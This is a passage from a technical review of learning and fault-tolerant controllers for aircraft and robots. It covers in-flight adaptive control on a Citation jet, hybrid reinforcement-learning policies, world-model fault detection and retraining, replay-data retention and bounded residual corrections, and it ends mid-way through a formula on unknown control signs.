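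On the ground, the engineers checked that the controller's commands had the right signs and that the computer could finish each step within a millisecond. They had also planned to connect the flight computer to a simulated Citation, but they had no aircraft model that worked with the computer's software. The sign check could not have prevented the two reversed-elevator trials, because it tested the connections between the computer and the control surfaces. The wrong sign arose later, from data the controller gathered in flight.

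The engineers introduced the parts of the controller one at a time. In the first flights, the computer only estimated the model. In later flights, it also estimated the cost-to-go. The engineers examined the results on the ground before they let the complete controller follow commands.

During the trials, one laptop could engage, disengage or reset the controller, while another displayed its performance. A "watchdog" compared the model's predictions with the measured motion so that the engineers could step in if the model deteriorated. Konatala and colleagues give no numerical limits at which the controller had to be disengaged, so the people watching seem to have made that decision.

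Such a watchdog can miss a wrong sign in G, because the prediction error stays small while the controls barely move. Directly checking the sign of G at the moment of freezing would probably have stopped both reversed-elevator trials before the controller took over. Konatala and colleagues propose monitoring Φ and P as well.

The computer generated all the commands, so the pilots did not fly the aircraft through the learning controller. This ruled out the pilot-induced oscillation seen on the F-15, but it also means the Citation trials provide no evidence about how pilots would respond to a controller that changes as they fly.

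### Certifying a controller that learns in service

Certification normally relies on testing the controller that will later fly. A controller that learns in service may come to behave differently than it did in the tests, so the regulator also has to judge how it will change. In 2024, Konatala and colleagues wrote that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace.

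The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published guidance on machine learning in March of that year. It covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. An automatic controller that changes its own policy fell outside this scope, and Konatala and colleagues say that their own work does too.

They also list technical obstacles, including vague specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of good monitoring tools. Engineers can calculate how much extra gain or delay a fixed linear controller will tolerate, but they have little theory for calculating these margins when the controller keeps changing. The Citation project instead simulated many slightly different aircraft, which can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain.

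The project did not test 4 of its 15 design requirements: quality of the response, turbulence, handling qualities and recovery from an engine failure. The tests showed that engineers can fly such a controller under supervision, but did not cover the emergencies for which an airline might want it.

### Trainable layers inside a frozen policy

Much of the Citation controller's difficulty came from starting without a trained policy. Teirlinck and van Kampen (2024), in *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning*, start from a policy that already flies well and adapt it. They tested this hybrid only in simulation, on a detailed model of the Citation in which the controller moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder together.

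The policy is first trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards a policy for performing well and for varying its actions, which helps it explore during training. In use, the policy always takes its average action.

They then freeze the trained network and insert a new layer after each of its two hidden layers. Each new layer starts as an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, so at first the hybrid behaves exactly like the SAC policy. For the scalar system, this is like writing the policy as u = −0.6wx with w = 1. If a fault cuts b to 0.3, learning should raise w to 1.7, which gives the best gain for the damaged machine, 1.02. In the real network, the new layers contain 8,192 adjustable weights, more than the frozen network has and far more than the 23 in the F-15's controller.

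Incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP) adjusts these weights during flight. It uses the same kind of local model as iADP, but its critic is a neural network that estimates how the future reward would change with each state variable. To update a weight, IDHP combines three pieces of information: which way the state should move, which way an action would move it, and how the weight affects the action. The second comes from G, so a wrong sign in G would train the policy in the wrong direction.

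An error in the size of G matters less. Teirlinck and van Kampen set the forgetting factor to 1, so the model never discounts old data. Thirty seconds into their tests, the elevator lost 70% of its effectiveness. Even if the model had started each test with no earlier data and the inputs had stayed similar, its estimate 30 seconds after the fault would still have been 65% of the healthy value, while the true value was 30%. The policy adapted anyway, probably because the estimate still had the right sign.

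The table shows average tracking error as a percentage of the command range. The policy had to follow changes in altitude and bank angle without letting the aircraft slip sideways.

| Condition | Fixed SAC policy | Hybrid | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.77% | 2.03% | 0.74 |
| Elevator 70% less effective | 7.99% | 2.53% | 5.46 |
| Ailerons 90% less effective | 3.28% | 2.46% | 0.82 |

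### What online learning adds to a fixed policy

The hybrid was better in all three cases, but only the elevator result is strong evidence of adaptation to a fault. The fault-free test in the table used steeper turns than the fault tests. With the fault tests' gentler turns and no fault, the errors were 2.76% for the fixed policy and 2.02% for the hybrid. The elevator fault added 5.2 percentage points to the fixed policy's error and 0.5 to the hybrid's. The aileron fault added about half a point to both.

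The fixed policy coped with the weak ailerons because it responded to the growing roll error, moving the ailerons by up to 26 degrees, compared with 4 degrees before the fault. This passive fault tolerance left little for online learning to correct. With the weak elevator, the fixed policy kept the aircraft stable but could not hold the commanded altitude accurately. The hybrid removed most of the altitude error.

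Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025), in *Safe & Intelligent Control*, compared fixed policies and hybrids more thoroughly, again in simulation. They also tried DSAC, a variant of SAC whose critic estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average, so that the policy can avoid risky states. They trained three policies with each algorithm and ran each policy five times. The table gives the average errors when the aircraft had to follow a changing roll command while holding its pitch and sideslip angles at zero.

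| Controller | No fault | Elevator 70% less effective | Ailerons 90% less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SAC | 16.6% | 18.4% | 28.5% |
| SAC hybrid | 4.1% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Fixed DSAC | 18.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| DSAC hybrid | 3.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of the improvement with the weak elevator also appeared on the healthy aircraft. Online learning reduced the SAC policies' error by 12.5 points on the healthy aircraft and 14.3 points with the weak elevator. For the DSAC policies, the reductions were 15.7 and 19.2 points. The aileron failure provides better evidence of fault tolerance this time, since it added 11.9 points to the fixed SAC policies' error but only 5.0 to the hybrid's.

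The fixed policies were weak baselines. Their average errors were 11.1% and 13.4% even when they only had to hold constant angles on a healthy aircraft. Some of the benefit of online learning therefore came from correcting poor training. This is still useful, because the quality of training varies. Online learning brought the DSAC policies' widely differing errors much closer together. But in one run that started from the worst DSAC policy, online learning made performance worse.

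Neither study compares the hybrid with a fixed policy that has an integrator, a standard component that adds up past errors and gradually increases the correction until a steady error disappears. The fixed policies respond only to the current error and rotation rates, so they cannot do this. An integrator might have removed much of the altitude error after the elevator fault, and far less can go wrong with one than with a network that has thousands of changing weights. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement requires reinforcement learning.

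Online learning also has drawbacks that can be hard to see in an average error. Both of Teirlinck and van Kampen's fault tests showed more oscillation with the hybrid, mainly in pitch. The DSAC hybrid at first followed the roll command worse than its fixed policy did, but caught up within a few seconds. A few seconds of poor control hardly affect an average over a long run, but they could matter a great deal just after a fault.

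The hybrid also needs initial online training. Teirlinck and van Kampen trained it for 60 seconds on a healthy aircraft before the tests, and it followed commands poorly for part of the first 20 seconds. Only 36 of 50 training runs with different random starting weights in the critic succeeded. Smaller starting weights raised the success rate to 100%, while larger ones reduced it to 48%. This sensitivity to starting weights is easy to correct in a simulator but harder to discover on an aircraft with an unforeseen fault.

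The simulations did not reproduce the sensor delays that may have caused errors in the Citation's controller. Both studies added noise and bias to the measurements but did not vary the delays. The noise and bias hardly changed the tracking errors, though Teirlinck and van Kampen saw more oscillation. The forgetting factor is also far from settled, since Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen list 0.7. At their 100 updates a second, a measurement a tenth of a second old would have less than 3% of the weight of a new one.

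Later work tries to make the online part learn faster. IDHP normally learns from one time step per update. In *A Multi-step and Eligibility Trace Approach to Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming*, Chan and van Kampen (2026) let the critic use rewards from two steps and the policy reuse its earlier update directions with decreasing weight. The combination followed commands better than ordinary IDHP in simulated flights with faults. They compared only online learners, not a robust fixed policy. A master's thesis by Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, keeps the hybrid structure but replaces the frozen part with a policy whose training takes uncertainty into account.

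The controller can return to a frozen policy if needed, which is a clear advantage over starting from nothing. Teirlinck and van Kampen propose resetting the new layers to identity matrices if online learning goes wrong, which would restore the original SAC policy at once. That policy stayed stable under both faults in their tests, so it would have been a reasonable fallback. They did not test the reset in flight or simulation, and it would need a monitor that could distinguish a learning failure from an aircraft fault.

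## Robots that detect a change and retrain themselves

The hybrid policies for the Citation never stopped learning, so they needed no rule for when to start or stop. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a robot controller with both rules. It runs a trained policy without further learning until its predictions go wrong, then retrains until several measures of learning have settled. Domberg and Schildbach tested it on two simulated walking robots and a real model car.

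### Predicting the next 15 steps

The controller uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). DreamerV3 trains a world model alongside a policy and a critic. The world model is a neural network that compresses sensor readings into an internal state, then predicts how that state will change after each action and what reward will follow. It can predict many steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

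Most users discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach keep it running as a fault detector. At every step it predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. Once those steps have passed, the program calculates the average error for each sensor variable x:

e(t) = (1/15) Σ |x̂(t+i) − x(t+i)|, for i = 1 to 15,

where x̂ is the prediction and x the measurement. The average of e over all variables is the observation error, and the same formula applied to rewards gives the reward error. Retraining starts when either one is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The observation error alone would not show whether a change affects the task, and the reward error alone may respond late or rarely.

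Looking 15 steps ahead makes some faults easier to detect. In the scalar system with b = 0.1 and x = 1, the healthy model predicts that the deviation will halve at each step, but it grows by 4% at each step. The error is 0.54 after one step and averages 1.32 over 15 steps. However, ordinary modelling errors also build up over 15 steps, and the full error for any moment is available only 15 steps later, or 0.75 seconds on the car.

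### Retraining on imagined sequences

After an alarm, the robot keeps operating and records what happens. The program excludes all data from before the change and refits the world model to the new records, starting from the existing network. It then trains the policy on imagined sequences, each starting from a recorded situation. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result and the reward, and the process repeats for 15 steps. The robot uses the updated policy to collect more data, and the cycle repeats.

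This reduces the number of real trials, but the policy still depends heavily on the critic. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so if the reward is steady, the 15 imagined steps account for only about 4% of the discounted total. The critic estimates the rest, and after a fault its estimates still reflect the healthy robot.

To judge when retraining is finished, Domberg and Schildbach watch the two prediction errors, the reward and three internal measures:

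- The dynamics loss shows how well the world model predicts the next internal state.
- The advantage magnitude shows how much the policy's actions differ in value from what the critic expected.
- The value loss shows how inaccurate the critic's estimates are.

These measures have to stay stable for some time, because a brief plateau can be misleading. For example, the world model may seem to have settled until the policy tries something the model has not yet learned to predict.

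### Results on a walker, a quadruped and a car

The table shows how long each robot took to regain stable behaviour, which was often well before retraining ended.

| Robot | Change | Runs | Steps to stable behaviour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | Gear ratio of one random joint halved | 10 | Under 10,000 | 2 minutes |
| Simulated ANYmal quadruped | Three actuators in one hind leg cut to a third of their speed | 9, plus a failed run | About 5,000 | 4 minutes |
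| Real 1:10 car | Move from simulation to reality | 1 | About 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Real 1:10 car | Socks on the rear wheels | 1 | About 10,000 | 8 minutes |

The walker recovered most of its reward but still tripped occasionally. Some of its random faults hardly affected it. The ANYmal at first stumbled and sometimes fell, and its slowest successful run finished retraining 17,000 steps after the damage, or about 14 minutes at the same rate. In the failed run, the measures never settled. Domberg and Schildbach plot this run separately, so the averages include only successful recoveries.

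The car had trained for 10 million steps in simulation. On the real track it drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. After its driving had stabilized, it spent another 30,000 steps learning to go faster and take corners more tightly. Retraining took about 33 minutes in total and ended when the reward was close to its level in simulation. The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels, and the reward fell by about 20% as the car slipped and spun in corners. It learned to drive slightly slower, with a slightly lower reward.

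The car experiments show that the whole loop can run on real hardware, but they don't test a broken component and appear to come from a single sequence. Domberg and Schildbach do not compare retraining with keeping the old policy. That comparison matters most for the walker, which could sometimes walk almost normally despite the damage.

They see no fundamental reason why the method could not adapt to any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. That seems too optimistic, because learning cannot restore control that the hardware no longer allows, and a robot that cannot get up after a fall cannot collect useful data.

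### How averaging hides a local fault

The socks barely changed the average observation error, although they sharply increased the error in the car's predicted rate of turn. The reward error presumably triggered the retraining.

Averaging dilutes a change in one variable. Suppose a robot has 20 variables whose prediction errors vary independently and by the same amount. If one error rises by three standard deviations, the average rises by only 3/√20 = 0.67 of its own standard deviation. That one error would have to rise by more than 13 standard deviations to trigger the alarm. But if all 20 errors rise by one standard deviation, the average rises by 4.5 of its own standard deviations, which triggers the alarm.

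Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, had already found this pattern. Global changes, such as stronger gravity, caused small errors in many variables, while local faults caused large errors in a few. They suggested monitoring individual variables or groups of them. Doing so would probably have detected the socks directly, but running more tests also produces more false alarms unless the thresholds rise.

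The same earlier experiments show that a large error doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Tripling the gear ratio of a simulated arm's elbow raised the average error from 0.4 to about 1.0, but the error had reached 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. The researchers also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error spiked, then returned to normal once the drone had regained its balance. An emergency stop, the response they suggested in 2025, might make sense after such a blow, but retraining would not, because the drone itself had not changed. The three-standard-deviation rule could still trigger retraining.

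A cumulative-sum test is less sensitive to brief disturbances. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies one to DreamerV3's dynamics loss, comparing each value with a trailing average. When gravity doubled in a simulated walker, the test raised an alarm within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. However, a trailing average adjusts to slow wear, so both this test and Domberg and Schildbach's could miss a gradual fault.

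Prediction errors also can't be used to detect a fault in a part that the robot is not using. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study actuators that are idle in the current task but needed for a later one. Their program therefore makes short test movements. The share of faults it detected ranged from 16.5% on a simulated humanoid to 99.5% on a simulated swimmer.

### Whether to discard the old data

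Domberg and Schildbach discard data from before the change because a car that kept training on it might go on taking corners too fast. They did not test this choice, but Yang did, using a simulated walker that kept learning after a sudden change.

One version kept all its old data, and another kept only the newest 10,000 transitions. With motor strength halved, the first version averaged a return of 172 over the next 30,000 frames and never improved. The second averaged 278, then 467 over the following 60,000 frames. A third version kept the old data but reset the part of the world model that predicts motion. It averaged only 183 at first because it had to relearn the dynamics, but eventually did almost as well as the second. In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the fault. When the detector triggered it after gravity doubled, the benefit over keeping all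 the data was similar.

Discarding old data hurt recovery after a milder change. When gravity rose by 50%, the walker that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded old data reached about 716.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a simple estimation problem. Suppose a program estimates a quantity from n_o old measurements and n_f new ones, all with noise variance σ². If the fault changed the quantity by M, the best weight for the old data is

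β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f).

Suppose the scalar system has σ = 1, 10,000 old samples and 20 new ones, with actions about as large as the noise. If b has fallen from 1 to 0.1, the old data should get only 6% of the weight. If b has fallen only to 0.9, the old data should get 83%, because 20 noisy samples are less informative than many slightly outdated ones. In this second case, the old data's weight drops to 9% once there are 1,000 new samples, which take 50 seconds to collect at 20 Hz. But the robot does not know M when it has to choose the weight.

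The robot also has no information about whether the change will last. The table gives the average returns that Yang and colleagues measured over five runs with a simulated walker. The last column is for a method that keeps a diverse sample of past experience.

| Change | Keep all data | Keep newest 10,000 | Keep a diverse sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength permanently halved | 177 | 323 | 387 |
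| One actuator permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength repeatedly halved and restored | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Old data became useful again whenever the original dynamics returned, as they might when a loose wire reconnects. The last row suggests that even a false alarm could do harm if the robot responds by restricting its data.

Another test was closer to Domberg and Schildbach's method because it cleared the memory only once, at the first change. This raised the return from 220 to 425 after a permanent loss of half the motor strength, but lowered it from 487 to 312 when the loss came and went. Discarding old data is therefore reasonable after severe, lasting damage, but a poor default response to alarms. Keeping a diverse sample looks safer when the kind of change is unknown, although on a simulated cheetah with a dead actuator, doing so helped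 less than keeping only recent data.

A program that detects a change reliably may still choose the wrong response. Yang and colleagues estimated the size of each change from the robot's actions and joint speeds. In all five runs, their detector found the permanent loss of motor strength one episode after it happened. But the program chose the better way to handle old data in only three runs, even though it analysed each complete recording afterwards.

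A controller can give old evidence less weight instead of deleting it. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) does this for a quadrotor that drops its payload in flight. Its program freezes most of the dynamics model and updates only the final linear layer. When a change seems likely, the program reduces confidence in its old estimate of that layer, so new measurements have more influence. It also keeps several hypotheses about when changes occurred, so it does not have to commit to one alarm. The program worked in real flights, but it updates a model for a planning controller and does not retrain a policy.

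### Losing the old skills

Discarding old data also makes it harder for the robot to return to earlier behaviour. If someone removes the socks, the car may have to learn to drive fast again. Domberg and Schildbach accept this loss because they want the robot to adapt to changes that contradict what it learned before. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) studied how different ways of reusing old data affect forgetting and skill transfer.

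A robot that keeps its old DreamerV3 policy as a fallback must also save the matching world model, because the policy depends on the world model's internal states. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) froze a policy that could solve a small grid-world task, then trained the world model on another task. In three runs, the frozen policy then scored at most 0.07 out of 1 on its original task, because the meaning of the internal states had changed.

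Keeping all the old data protected the world model better than it protected the policy. After four tasks, the model still predicted the rewards of a task that the policy could no longer perform reliably. Nijjer recovered the skill in all three runs, without new real trials, by having the policy imitate the best sequences that the model generated. Ordinary DreamerV3 training inside the frozen model did not recover it in any of them. The experiments used small grid worlds, but they suggest that a robot should archive its old data even if it excludes them from retraining.

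### Deciding when retraining is finished

Stable learning measures do not guarantee that the robot works. They might all settle in a robot that has learned to lie motionless, because it could predict its own future accurately and have a critic that correctly expects little reward. Domberg and Schildbach therefore consider reward among the most meaningful criteria and recommend task-specific checks, such as whether the robot can keep its balance.

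The reward threshold is difficult to set, because even the best policy for a damaged machine may earn less than the old policy did before the fault. A program that waits for the old performance might never stop training, while one that stops at any plateau might keep a poor policy that further training could improve. Domberg and Schildbach give no numerical limits for their measures, so their test leaves much of this judgement to the designer.

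Two examples illustrate the choice of when to stop retraining. An inspection robot with a faulty joint in a factory may need to learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment. It can stop once it meets a minimum safety requirement, even if its learning measures are still changing. A planetary rover that gets stuck has nobody to repair it, so it may have to keep adapting until it can do its job, despite the risk of more damage.

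Nguyen and Huynh offer a more explicit test for whether a recovered policy is ready to use. Their program predicts the policy's average return μ and its standard deviation s, then calculates a cautious lower bound:

L = μ − s√((1 − α)/α).

α is the accepted probability that the true return will be lower than the bound. For α = 0.1 the bound is μ − 3s, so a prediction of 0.9 ± 0.1 gives a bound of 0.6. If the task requires a return of 0.7, the robot uses its fallback controller, even though the expected return is high enough.

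The bound is only as accurate as the model it is based on. In one set of simulations, it was wrong in about 15% of cases. In another, with fault severities that the program had not used for calibration, it was wrong in 27%, even though the program chose the fallback 64% of the time. The method also assumes that only one part has changed. It is still more useful than a convergence test, because a policy can stop improving without being good enough.

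### Falls and crashes during learning

Domberg and Schildbach say safety is an unresolved problem. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they call such unpredictable behaviour a frequent "dealbreaker" in practice. Their ANYmal fell only in simulation, and the real car was small enough to survive its crashes. They do not report how many falls or crashes occurred during each recovery, so the recovery times do not show how much physical damage a robot might suffer while relearning.

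Training in a world model still requires risky data. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained a real two-legged robot to carry a 15 kg payload, about 80% of its own weight, and to walk on an oily surface. The old policy failed all five trials in each condition. After retraining, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. The system did not detect the changes automatically, and the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data with 20 different policies for each condition before retraining.

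The variety mattered because, in simulation, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted stable walking for a new policy that immediately fell. Prediction errors also accumulated over long imagined sequences. On a slippery simulated floor, policies trained on two-second sequences succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% for those trained on 20-second sequences. Domberg and Schildbach's robots can correct such errors because they keep trying the new policy in reality, but the data that corrects them may come from a fall. Dai and colleagues avoid trying each update on the robot, but they need broad data in advance and leave how to collect it safely to future work.

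Faster learning would shorten the dangerous period. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with an inaccurate model, and it then adapted on a real quadrotor within two updates, or 10 seconds of flight. Their program starts from a simple physics model, learns only the acceleration that model fails to predict, and calculates directly how changes to the policy would affect the simulated flight. It updates the policy continuously from recent data, so it cannot miss an alarm or stop too early. But the drone starts using each new policy without a separate safety test.

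For their own system, Domberg and Schildbach suggest safe reinforcement learning or a supervising controller that could block dangerous actions before the robot tries them. They have not tested either with the retraining loop.

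## Keeping the trained policy and learning only a correction

A robot that retrains its whole policy can adapt to many kinds of damage, but it can also lose behaviour that still worked. A more cautious approach is to choose in advance which part of the controller may change. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, leave the trained policy untouched and add a small, bounded correction to its output. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, adapt a single layer of a network that helps to steer a spacecraft, and prove a limit on the spacecraft's tracking error. Both groups tested their designs only in simulation.

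### Learning from the healthy gait

Jayasinghe and colleagues imitate the cerebellum, a part of the brain that fine-tunes movement, with a controller that compares the damaged robot's motion with its healthy motion. Before deployment, they run the frozen policy on the healthy simulated robot and record the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint. A damaged robot may walk more slowly, so the controller looks up these recordings by phase (how far the robot is through its stride) instead of by time.

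For a joint with measured angle q and reference angle q_d, the error is

r = (q̇_d − q̇) + c(q_d − q),

where the constant c sets how much position counts relative to velocity. The corrective action for all joints is

a_res = g(W_fast + W_slow)Φ.

Φ is a list of 2,500 features, each a fixed random combination of the joint readings and the reference acceleration. The matrices W_fast and W_slow turn these features into joint commands, and the gain g sets how strongly the correction acts. After each step, the weights change in proportion to r and Φ, so a joint that lags behind its reference gets a stronger push when similar features recur. Four sets of weights cover different parts of the stride, and a dead zone stops the learning when errors are small.

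The fast weights learn 25 times as quickly as the slow ones but gradually decay, which suits brief disturbances. The slow weights do not decay, so they can store the correction for a lasting fault. However, if the robot holds still, the correction fades within about a second, whatever the slow weights have learned. This happens because each feature is the difference between a short-term and a longer-term average, with time constants of 0.03 and 0.30 seconds, and the two averages converge when the robot stops moving. The design therefore suits a walking robot better than one that has to hold a heavy load in place.

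The gain shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step and grows by a fixed amount whenever the average reward is clearly below the best seen so far. With a similar gate that compares the reward with a level recorded when the robot was healthy, the correction changed the healthy robot's average return by less than 0.5%. But a low reward does not show whether the correction is helping. If the correction makes the robot stumble, the reward falls and the rule strengthens the correction.

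### Gains under moderate faults

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested the controller on standard simulated robots, including a humanoid and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints. They trained each policy on a healthy robot with soft actor-critic, then introduced faults that the controller had not seen. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over 30 runs. "Trained on faults" is a fixed policy trained with random faults. "Identifies faults" is a policy that also receives estimates of the fault's type and severity from a second network.

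| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | Trained on faults | Identifies faults | Frozen policy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak actuators | 3,612 ± 594 | 3,093 ± 626 | 7,548 ± 250 | 7,239 ± 2,159 |
| HalfCheetah, more joint damping | 5,093 ± 1,165 | 3,491 ± 541 | 8,810 ± 251 | 7,502 ± 1,281 |
| HalfCheetah, more ground friction | 11,958 ± 4,085 | 12,315 ± 410 | 11,738 ± 2,350 | 19,517 ± 3,834 |
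| Humanoid, weak actuators | 8,168 ± 4,702 | 11,620 ± 6,410 | 5,754 ± 1,771 | 13,981 ± 5,624 |
| Humanoid, more joint damping | 10,108 ± 5,556 | 12,597 ± 5,633 | 7,790 ± 1,112 | 15,282 ± 5,979 |
| Humanoid, more ground friction | 11,099 ± 4,909 | 14,694 ± 2,728 | 9,265 ± 1,064 | 19,825 ± 7,932 |

Jayasinghe and colleagues summarise these results as gains of up to 66% on HalfCheetah and 53% on Humanoid. The averages in the table imply gains of 47% to 100% on HalfCheetah and 51% to 79% on Humanoid. Adding up the returns across the three faults gives a gain of 66% for HalfCheetah, which matches the reported figure, but 67% for Humanoid, which does not.

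The variation between runs matters more than this discrepancy. With weak actuators, the correction raised the humanoid's average return by 5,813, but individual runs varied by about as much. If the returns were normally distributed, roughly one corrected run in five would have a lower return than a randomly chosen run of the frozen policy. The average improvement is probably real, but a user could not rely on it in a single emergency.

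The results also depend on the robot. On HalfCheetah, the policy that identifies faults had trained on the same kinds of fault and did better than the correction in two of three cases. On the humanoid, it did worse than the plain frozen policy. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the correction improved returns by only 20% to 24%, and a simpler correction did slightly better for two of the three faults.

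Removing the reward-based adjustment from the controller lowered HalfCheetah's return with weak actuators from 7,239 to 5,843. Removing each of the other parts on its own had a smaller effect, and using a single learning speed instead of fast and slow weights made almost no difference under higher friction.

### Severe faults and lasting corrections

Ant did worse with the correction than with the frozen policy alone when damping or friction was very high, and so did the humanoid at some of its most severe fault levels. The humanoid's actuator and damping faults affected only the hips, knees and ankles. When Jayasinghe and colleagues applied comparable faults to every joint, the robot collapsed almost immediately with or without the correction.

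The reference may be part of the problem, because this controller keeps pulling the robot back towards its healthy gait, whereas the damaged hexapod recovered by finding a different one. A humanoid with badly weakened legs may need shorter steps or a wider stance, but the controller would treat these as errors. Small errors in the phase also did more harm under severe faults.

If the robot keeps needing the same correction, Jayasinghe and colleagues propose moving that correction out of the learning controller so that the controller can respond to new faults. After the controller has settled, they record the features and corrections and fit a fixed linear adapter to them by regression. The adapter then replaces the learning controller and adds its output to the frozen policy's. On HalfCheetah, the adapter generally did as well as or better than continued learning, but only under the fault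 that produced its data.

Each type and severity of fault needed its own adapter, because fitting one adapter to all of them jointly was unstable. A robot would therefore have to recognise when the fault changed. Otherwise, if a loose wire reconnected, for example, the adapter would keep correcting for a weakness that no longer existed.

### Using motor readings to activate the correction

Signals other than the reward can also activate a correction. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use each motor's temperature, current and supply voltage. Their network multiplies each command from a frozen policy by a factor between 0.25 and 1.75 and adds an offset of up to 0.30, where commands range from −1 to 1. When all the readings are normal, the network leaves the command unchanged.

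The correction was also tested on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per condition. When the shoulder motor was hot, the arm lifted an object in 85% of trials with the correction and 75% without it. When the wrist was hot too, the rates were 85% and 70%. The differences are only two and three extra successes, but they come from real heating.

If the trigger makes the robot perform badly, its influence does not grow unless the extra effort heats the motors or strains the power supply. The trigger detects only faults that affect motor-temperature or power-supply readings. A bent link might leave these readings normal, and the correction would then never start.

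### A bounded correction does not bound the state

Jayasinghe and colleagues derive a limit on the correction from limits on its parts. The length of WΦ is at most ‖W‖·‖Φ‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If neither weight matrix exceeds W_max, the features never exceed Φ_max and the gain never exceeds g_max, then

‖a_res‖ ≤ g_max(‖W_fast‖ + ‖W_slow‖)‖Φ‖ ≤ 2g_max·W_max·Φ_max.

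Their version has no factor of 2, so it holds only if W_max limits the sum of the two matrices. Φ_max is a more serious difficulty because the features grow with joint speed. They are bounded only if the robot's motion is bounded, and a safety proof would need to show that it is.

The controller also clips the correction to a magnitude of 0.15 for each joint, regardless of how the robot moves. In HalfCheetah, which has six joints and commands from −1 to 1, the correction vector therefore has a length of at most 0.15√6 ≈ 0.37. *CAPABLE* (2026) uses a similar limit of 0.1 for each of six arm commands.

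The scalar system shows what such a limit achieves. Add a correction v of at most 0.15 to the usual action, u = −0.6x + v, which gives

x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6b)x(t) + bv(t).

On the healthy machine this is 0.5x + v, so even the worst corrections cannot hold x above 0.15/0.5 = 0.30. With b = 0.3 the limit rises to 0.045/0.08 = 0.56. The old policy is stable in both cases, so bounding the correction also limits the harm it can do.

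With b = 0.1, the next deviation is 1.04x + 0.1v. The best available correction, v = −0.15, lowers it by 0.015, while the instability adds 0.04x. If x is above 0.375, it keeps growing even though every correction stays within its limit. A larger limit could prevent this growth, but it involves the same trade-off as the F-15's weight limits.

Jayasinghe and colleagues call their architecture safe in several respects but say that they provide no formal stability guarantee. They saw no divergence in their experiments, which is useful evidence for the faults they simulated but does not prove that limiting the correction also limits the robot's motion.

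### When the machine needs the opposite action

Their controller also has a gate that discards any correction opposed to the frozen policy. It multiplies each joint's correction by the policy's command for that joint, sums the products, and drops the whole correction if the sum is negative. This makes sense for a weak actuator, which usually needs more of the same command. Removing the gate reduced performance in many of the tests, but none of the reported faults reversed an actuator, which would need a correction opposed to the policy's command.

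If crossed wiring changes b from 1 to −1, the old action −0.6x gives a growth factor of 1.7. The machine now needs +0.6x, which takes a correction of +1.2x, but the gate blocks this correction because it opposes the policy's action. When the deviation is positive, the learning rule produces a negative correction, as it would on a healthy machine. The gate allows this correction because it has the same sign as the policy's action, and on the reversed machine it increases the deviation further.

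A fault can require a correction that opposes the old policy's action even when it hasn't reversed the action's effect. If b rises to 4, the old policy gives a factor of −1.3, so the machine overshoots by more at each step. It needs a smaller action, just as the X-15 needed a lower gain when it fell into denser air, but the gate would block that correction too.

Because the gate uses the total across joints, it can allow a correction that opposes the policy at one joint if the corrections at other joints agree with the policy strongly enough. The clip would still prevent the correction from turning a command of 0.5 into −0.5, which takes a change of 1.0, almost seven times the limit.

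Reversed controls have destroyed a real vehicle. On Vega rocket flight VV17 in 2020, wrongly connected control lines inverted the upper stage's steering commands, according to the launch company Arianespace. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17 Independent Enquiry Commission announces conclusions* reports that nobody detected the error before the flight.

Control theorists have studied the problem of an unknown sign for decades. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey of adaptive controllers that keep errors within set limits, explains that such a controller has to try both directions. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, describe a solution that Roger Nussbaum's work of 1983 inspired. For a system with one state and one input, it sets

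u = N(k)x, with N(k) = k·sin√k,

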